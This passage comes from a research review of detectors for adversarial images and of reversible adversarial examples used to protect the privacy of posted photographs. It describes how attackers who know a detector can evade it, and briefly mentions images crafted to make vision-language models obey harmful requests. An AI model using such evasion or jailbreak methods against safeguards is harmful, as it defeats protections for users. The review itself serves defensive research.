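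An attacker could try to restore the classifier's confidence by pushing the image further past the boundary, but that would require a larger perturbation, which the image stream is better at detecting. PACA's weakness is that both of its streams are neural networks, so the argument Liu and colleagues made for their detector's safety does not apply to it.

### Attacks outside the training set

A defender rarely knows which attack to expect. Chen and colleagues trained detectors on one attack and tested them on another. SRM's accuracy was often around 50%, while PACA did much better, especially when trained on SparseFool or elastic-net images. Bonnet and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that their detectors generalised well. In their tests, SRM trained only on FGSM caught about as many images from the other three attacks as from FGSM.

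The choice of attacks explains some of this disagreement. SRM could hardly detect SparseFool on ImageNet even after training on it, so training on other attacks was unlikely to work, and Bonnet and colleagues didn't include a sparse attack. The scoring method may explain some of the rest. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that labels everything normal is 50% accurate. A detector trained on strong attacks might do this with weak ones, even though it rates them as slightly more likely to be adversarial than normal images. Bonnet and colleagues set the threshold from the false alarm rate, so this small difference can still improve the detector's results.

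Peng, Wang and colleagues at Beihang University (2024) independently tested the 2019 USTC detector in *AED-PADA*. They trained it on each of ten older attacks in turn and tested it on seven newer ones, with no pixel value changing by more than 2 levels. Its average accuracy on ImageNet was 84.5% for attacks on ResNet-18 and 85.1% for attacks on VGG-16. Three of the four other existing detectors they compared did little better than guessing or did worse. Training on several attacks at once raised the USTC detector's averages to 93.4% and 93.2%. The paper's new method, which also learns from several attacks, exceeded 99%.

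After training on a single attack, the USTC detector correctly identified about 95% of images for two of the new attacks but only about 65% for TI-FGSM, a weakness not visible in the averages. TI-FGSM smooths the gradient over neighbouring pixels before each step, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together, which probably disturbs the differences between them less.

Peng and colleagues also tested small images, on which Liu and colleagues had warned that the method performs poorly. The detector still averaged 84% to 85% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy changed little when the training and test images came from attacks on different classifiers. Changing the image collection had a much larger effect. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 reached only 53.2% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, while one trained on SVHN reached 78.2% on CIFAR-10. The detector again did worse on very small perturbations.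 When it was trained on changes of up to 2 levels and tested on changes of 1, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.0% to 58.3% on SVHN. All the attacks capped the change to each pixel, so these tests don't cover attacks like SparseFool, which change a few pixels a lot.

### Attackers who know about the detector

In 2021 Bryniarski and colleagues reported in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that an attacker with full knowledge could defeat a detector built on SPAM features, though they did not test SRM. SPAM is the kind of hand-designed feature set that Liu and colleagues had expected to make secondary attacks difficult. A detector that doesn't use a neural network may take more work to attack, but a defender can't rely on that for protection. SRM might be harder to defeat because it has many more features, but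 it works much as SPAM does, so there is no clear reason to think it would be safe in principle.

Chen and colleagues tested PACA against an attacker who knew about it. They added the detector's loss to the Carlini-Wagner attack's objective so that the attack would target both the classifier and the detector. The modified attack had a success rate of 7.0% on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the ordinary attack, which apparently only had to fool the classifier, a much easier task.

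A low success rate can mean that the detector is strong or that the attack is weak. The perturbations were only about 11% larger than in the ordinary attack. If the distances are on the same scale as the PGD limit, the perturbations were still roughly a seventieth of the largest distortion the PGD setting allowed. An attacker willing to make larger changes, still too small for most people to notice, might have done considerably better.

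Other researchers kept the hand-designed features and added a neural network. Gao's *Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (2021) describes a two-stream detector that combines image features with SRM noise features. Qin, Chen and colleagues, again with Zhang and Yu, took a similar approach in *Feature Fusion Based Adversarial Example Detection Against Second-Round Adversarial Attacks* (2023, first online July 2022). They wanted the hand-designed features to resist secondary attacks and the learned ones to catch the sparse perturbations that steganalysis misses. They compress the hand-designed features before combining the two sets, because thousands of them could outweigh the learned ones. They report an average detection rate of over 95% and a success rate of about 10% for attacks adapted to the detector.

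The groups that built PACA and the fusion detector also designed the attacks against them, so the 7% and 10% figures are weaker evidence than they would be from an outside team. After one or two attacks fail, a designer has less reason to keep looking for one that works than an outsider who wants to break the system. Bonnet and colleagues complain that most papers proposing a defence "do not seriously challenge it". The SPAM result, which came from outsiders, shows why outside testing matters.

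### Steganalysis in recent detectors

By the mid-2020s, the 2019 detector was mainly a baseline for newer methods, although parts of it remain in use. Peng and colleagues use three filters from SRM to bring out faint noise before passing it to a neural network. Adding this filtered view to the ordinary image raised their average accuracy by about 0.6 points on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the filters help, but most of the accuracy comes from the rest of the method.

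In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) describe ADNet, a 2022 neural detector that combines steganalysis with an attention mechanism. They report a best accuracy of 93.84% on ImageNet for the same four attacks that Liu and colleagues used. They also describe ADNet as resilient to attacks on itself because it works independently of the classifier, but that independence wouldn't stop an attacker with a copy of ADNet from computing its gradient.

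*Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that newer attacks using generative models evade earlier detectors. These attacks concentrate their changes in detailed and prominent parts of the picture and leave the background almost alone. Steganographers also favour busy areas, so SRM may well struggle with these attacks, but the paper's main comparison didn't include a steganalysis detector.

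Hand-designed features are still in use. In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe each image with just 51 numbers, mostly statistics of its frequencies and of the strength and direction of its edges, and pass them to a small classifier. They report 86% to 99.6% accuracy on attacks outside the training set. On images designed to make vision-language models obey harmful requests, accuracy was 86.8% when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels and 98.2% when there was no limit. That test used only about 200 images per setting, and the main experiments don't include an attacker who knows the detector.

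This kind of detector still has difficulty generalising. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) uses frequency statistics to detect attacks on super-resolution models, which enlarge images and fill in detail. The researchers trained the detector on two such models at a time and tested it on a third. It was 96.6% accurate on one test model and 86.4% on another, but only 50.0% on the last, where it flagged none of the adversarial images.

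## Adversarial images that can be turned back into the original

The USTC group's second method uses adversarial perturbations to protect people who post photographs online. They may not want every company that collects a picture to work out automatically who or what it shows. If they post an adversarial version, classifiers should mislabel it, while it looks the same to friends. But the perturbation also fools software that the user wants to use, and a user who kept only the posted copy has lost the original. The reversible adversarial example (RAE) is meant to solve both problems.

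The group described the idea in two papers that are easy to confuse. *Reversible Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2018) is a short preprint by Jiayang Liu, Dongdong Hou, Weiming Zhang and Nenghai Yu, all of USTC. It hides the perturbation in the adversarial image without encrypting it, so anyone who knows the method can restore the original. Liu and Zhang later replaced it with a much longer paper, *Unauthorized AI cannot Recognize Me* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), written with three researchers from the University of Tsukuba and RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. The longer paper adds encryption, which lets the user choose who can restore the image. It keeps the preprint's date, although it cites work from 2020, and it appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2023.

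### From the photo to the protected photo and back

The successor's method has four steps:

1. The user makes an adversarial example with an existing attack.
2. A program compresses the perturbation (the adversarial image minus the original) and encrypts it with the public key of the classifier that the user has authorised. Anyone can encrypt data with a public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.
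3. The program embeds the encrypted data in the adversarial image by reversible data hiding, which produces the RAE.
4. The authorised classifier extracts the data, which also gives it back the exact adversarial image. It then decrypts the perturbation and subtracts it.

Compression has to come before encryption, because well-encrypted data looks random and can't be compressed much. The experiments use RSA, a standard public-key system. Liu and colleagues suggest that other schemes could give finer control, for instance by letting only public bodies decrypt the data, or by preventing anyone from decrypting it before a certain date.

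An unauthorised company can also extract the data, but can't read it because it is encrypted. This only stops the company from recovering the exact original. The company may need only a version of the picture that its classifier can label correctly, and it might get one by blurring or compressing the RAE.

### Shifting the histogram

The successor explains reversible data hiding with a simple method based on the image's histogram, the count of how many pixels have each value. The program finds the most common value, a, and lowers every smaller value by one. This leaves the value a − 1 unused, so the program can use it to store data. It goes through the pixels whose value is a, leaving the pixel alone to store a 0 and lowering it by one to store a 1:

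$$x' = \begin{cases} x-1 & \text{if } x<a\\ x-m & \text{if } x=a\\ x & \text{if } x>a\end{cases}$$

Here m is the next bit of the message. Suppose the peak value is 5, the message is 10 (a 1 followed by a 0), and the pixels are 5, 4, 5, 7, 3. The first 5 becomes 4 to store the 1, and the second stays at 5 to store the 0. The original 4 and 3 each drop by one and the 7 stays the same, so the marked pixels are 4, 3, 5, 7, 2.

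The receiver reads every 4 as a 1 and every 5 as a 0, which gives the message 1, 0. Adding one to every value of 4 or less then restores 5, 4, 5, 7, 3 exactly. (A pixel that is already 0 can't go any lower, a case the printed formula leaves out.)

This simple version stores one bit for each pixel at the peak value. The group instead used a more efficient method that Zhang, Yu and others published in 2013. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it could embed about 1 bit per pixel value on average, or around 270,000 bits in a 299 by 299 pixel colour image.

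### Making the perturbation fit

An FGSM perturbation just fits, because one bit per pixel value can record whether the value went up or down. BIM can change each value by any whole number up to ε in either direction. The paper's count is 3 bits per value at ε = 4, 4 bits at ε = 8 and 5 bits at ε = 16. This is slightly too low, since there are nine whole numbers from −4 to 4 and 3 bits can distinguish only eight, but compression may make up the difference.

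Liu and colleagues therefore group the pixels into blocks of 3, 4 or 5, depending on ε, and give each block one perturbation value per colour channel. A block of four needs 4 bits in total, or 1 bit per pixel.

The easiest way to do this is to finish the attack and then average the perturbation over each block, but averaging can cancel much of the perturbation. If the perturbations in a block of three are 4, −4 and 1, their average rounds to 0 and the block returns to its original values. The paper's formula for this step also has the sign reversed. It subtracts the adversarial average from the original average and then adds the result to the original, which would push the image away from the adversarial version.

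The alternative is to smooth the perturbation inside the attack's loop. The program keeps one perturbation value per block from the start and computes the gradient with respect to that value, so each step optimizes the change to the block as a whole. This takes more computation, but the attack never relies on detail within a block that smoothing would later remove.

### How much of the attack survives

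The 2018 preprint tested 10,000 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16. Making the images reversible reduced the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate from 99.4% to 95.8%, and DeepFool's from 98.8% to 84.2%. The successor used 100,000 photographs that Inception v3 classified correctly. The table shows the percentage that fooled it after each attack:

| Attack | Ordinary | Reversible, smoothed afterwards | Reversible, smoothed in the loop |
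|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, ε = 4 | 96.7 | 73.8 | 81.0 |
| BIM, ε = 8 | 97.8 | 83.6 | 94.7 |
| BIM, ε = 16 | 99.8 | 89.5 | 97.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 98.6 | 28.7 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 50 | 99.2 | 81.4 | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 100 | 99.7 | 95.5 | – |

Higher values of κ, the Carlini-Wagner confidence setting, push the image further past the boundary between labels. At κ = 0, the smoothing and embedding seem to push most images back across that boundary. In-loop smoothing took too long to be practical for this attack.

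The κ = 0 result is hard to reconcile with the preprint, where the same setting kept a success rate of 95.8%. The classifiers differ, and the preprint used no smoothing. These differences may not fully explain the gap, because a very small perturbation should compress well and need little smoothing. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

### Perturbations too strong to store

Stronger perturbations survive embedding better, but they also take more space. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a panda photograph attacked with Carlini-Wagner at κ = 100. Storing the perturbation would take 316,311 bits, but the image had room for only 114,986.

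Yin and colleagues, who include Weiming Zhang, avoid storing the perturbation by transforming the original image to look like its adversarial version. Their program cuts both images into small blocks and pairs each original block with an adversarial block whose pixel values have a similar spread. It shifts the original block's average pixel value to match its partner's and rotates the block by whichever multiple of 90 degrees fits best. It then embeds a record of the pairings, shifts and rotations so the receiver can undo them without error. For the panda image, this record took 105,966 bits, and its length depends little on the strength of the attack.

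They also measured how much each method alters the picture, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{255}{\mathrm{RMSE}}$$

RMSE is the root-mean-square difference in pixel values, so a higher PSNR means a closer match, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. Yin and colleagues say people can see distortion below about 30 dB. For BIM at ε = 4, the ordinary adversarial images averaged 37.7 dB, or a typical change of about 3 levels. The preprint's method lowered the average to 22.6 dB, or about 19 levels, so hiding the data altered the picture far more than the attack had. The disguise method scored 30.8 dB.

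On 5,000 photographs, the disguised images fooled Inception v3 94.8% of the time for Carlini-Wagner at κ = 100, compared with 55.0% for the preprint's method. For DeepFool, the preprint's method did better, with 84.2% compared with 54.7% for the disguise. DeepFool's perturbations take little space, so storing them does less damage than storing the record of the disguise. This comparison doesn't include the successor's pixel blocks, with which Liu and colleagues report 95.5% for the same Carlini-Wagner setting. The disguise may therefore have little advantage over the successor, though the two papers used different photographs.

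### Classifiers the user has never seen

All these success rates are for the classifier that the attack was designed to fool. A user who wants to hide from unknown companies can't compute the gradients of their classifiers, so the protection depends on transfer, meaning that the images must also fool classifiers they weren't designed for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on unknown classifiers matter more in real use.

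RAEs are much less effective against classifiers they weren't made for. Those made for Inception v3 with in-loop BIM at ε = 8 fooled three other classifiers on only 26% to 35% of images. Ordinary BIM did only a little better, at 31% to 41%, so most of the weakness comes from the attack rather than from making it reversible. FGSM was less effective against Inception v3 but transferred better, and its reversible version fooled the other classifiers about half the time. Reversible Carlini-Wagner images fooled them about 1% of the time or less, even at κ = 100. The three classifiers were also closely related to Inception v3, and one was a version of Inception v3 trained to resist attacks.

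Du, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried the USTC method on a wider range of classifiers in *DP-TRAE*. With ε = 8, images made for Inception v3 fooled nine other classifiers on 4–9% of photographs. Their own method raised this to 25–47%, and to 35–81% when they made the images with ResNet-50.

DP-TRAE first attacks a known classifier, using techniques that help the attack transfer to other classifiers, such as randomly resizing the image before each step. To save space, it gives all three colour channels the same perturbation, rounds it to a few levels, and stores the most common levels as short codes. It then adapts the image to a particular target by changing blocks of pixels, querying the target for its label probabilities, and keeping changes that make the right label less likely. With both stages, DP-TRAE fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images. It also fooled a commercial Baidu image-recognition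 service on 92% of 50 images.

The second stage is of limited use to someone posting a holiday photo, because they don't know which classifiers will process it and usually can't query them. The transfer rates from the first stage are more relevant to that user.

DP-TRAE recovers the original images only approximately, although Du and colleagues describe the recovery as lossless. They report a PSNR of 48.9 dB for the restored images, so a typical pixel value is still off by about one level. This is probably because DP-TRAE hides its data by overwriting the lowest-order bits of pixels, which erases the original bits. The loss hardly matters for classification, since the restored images all received the right label.

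Fan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and transferable reversible adversarial attacks utilizing YUV color space*, kept the recovery error-free while trying to improve transfer to other models. They attacked only the image's brightness and embedded the recovery data in its colour information, so the data didn't overwrite the perturbation.

### One network that runs both ways

Embedding recovery data in a finished adversarial image always changes it somewhat. *RevINN* (2026), presented at CVPR, avoids this step by using an invertible neural network, whose layers can run backwards to compute the input from the output. The network splits the image into one low-frequency part, which holds the broad shapes, and three high-frequency parts, which hold edges and texture. It exchanges information between these parts until the classifier gives a wrong label, then reassembles the image. The authorised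 user recovers the original by running the network in reverse.

The main benefit of *RevINN* is that it distorts images much less. Against Swin-T, a modern classifier, it had a success rate of 99.0% with a PSNR of 50.6 dB, while RAE-YUV, apparently the method from Fan and colleagues, reached 86.5% at 42.1 dB. The success rates were about equal on two of the four classifiers tested, but RevINN's images were closer to the originals on all four. Its recovery is approximate, since the paper says only that the restored components "closely match the original ones".

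In the USTC method, restoring a picture requires a private key, even for someone who knows the algorithm. If recovery requires only an invertible network, anyone who obtains a copy of the network can undo the protection. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) addresses this problem for face recognition. It trains the protecting network together with a recovery module, which needs a key, and a simulated attacker, which tries to restore the face without one.

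### Vision-language models and other targets

Vision-language models can answer open questions about a photograph, including what its owner probably earns, whereas a classifier only assigns it a label. *Imperceptible and Reversible Adversarial Examples against Vision-Language Models for Privacy Protection* (Lu, Li and colleagues, July 2026) presents CloakDiff, a system for protecting photographs from these models. It uses an image generator to subtly alter a photograph so that the model interprets it differently. An invertible network then hides the entire original photograph inside the altered one.

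CloakDiff reduced the Qwen2.5 model's score for inferring a person's occupation from 0.39 to 0.18, and its score for inferring education from 0.52 to 0.36. Lu and colleagues report an average reduction of 45% across three models and five personal attributes, but the scores they list give about 41%. Either way, the models' scores stayed above half their original level on average.

Other researchers have made visible adversarial patches reversible by storing the recovery data in the rest of the image, and *IO-RAE* (2026) applies the idea to audio recordings.

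### After a social network recompresses the picture

Social networks commonly recompress uploaded photographs, usually as JPEG or WebP files. JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, which slightly changes many pixel values. These changes can damage both the hidden data and the perturbation.

Histogram shifting can't tolerate such changes. In the earlier example, if compression turned the first marked pixel from 4 back to 5, the receiver would read the message as 0, 0. With encrypted data, one wrong bit can make a whole section unreadable. Yin and colleagues' disguise method stores its record in a similar way and should fail for the same reason. Exact recovery is still possible when a service stores files unaltered, as with the cloud backups the 2018 preprint also mentions.

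The perturbation often doesn't survive compression either. In *Invertible Image Dataset Protection* (2021), a collaboration between USTC and Fudan University, Chen, Zeng and colleagues compressed protected images and measured how many ResNet-50 then labelled correctly. Lower accuracy means better protection. On unprotected images from the same collection, the classifier was about 95% accurate.

| Protection | Uncompressed | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 50 |
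|---|---|---|---|
| USTC method, BIM | 19.2% | 48.8% | 81.9% |
| USTC method, Carlini-Wagner | 43.4% | 92.9% | 92.3% |
| Disguise method, BIM | 57.2% | 58.6% | 62.3% |
| RAEG | 6.8% | 8.2% | 17.1% |

Even mild compression almost completely removed the protection of the Carlini-Wagner version. An unauthorised company could do the same deliberately, without decrypting anything.

RAEG, the method from this paper, is much more robust because its invertible network was trained with simulated compression, blurring and resizing. It did less well on another image collection, where ResNet-50 correctly labelled 75% of its adversarial images after compression at quality 50. It also alters the picture more visibly, with a PSNR of about 28 dB. It recovers the original only approximately, with a PSNR of roughly 39 to 48 dB without compression. Chen and colleagues show an image restored after JPEG compression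 at quality 70, but give no measurements of recovery after compression.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-recoverable Adversarial Examples*, also designed their method for social networks. They train one network to attack and another to remove the perturbation, and aim for near-lossless recovery. DP-TRAE's attack still succeeded 82.3% of the time after JPEG compression, but that test didn't measure recovery, and compression would probably destroy the data in the images' lowest-order bits.

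CloakDiff reports the clearest measurements of recovery. The restored image scores 44.4 dB if the protected image has not been compressed, 36.4 dB after WebP compression and 30.3 dB after JPEG compression. At 30.3 dB, a typical pixel value is off by about 8 levels. Saving the protected image as a PNG also lowers the score to 36.4 dB. PNG is lossless, so this drop probably comes from rounding the network's output to whole pixel values. If so, the 44.4 dB score applies only before the protected image is saved as an ordinary file.
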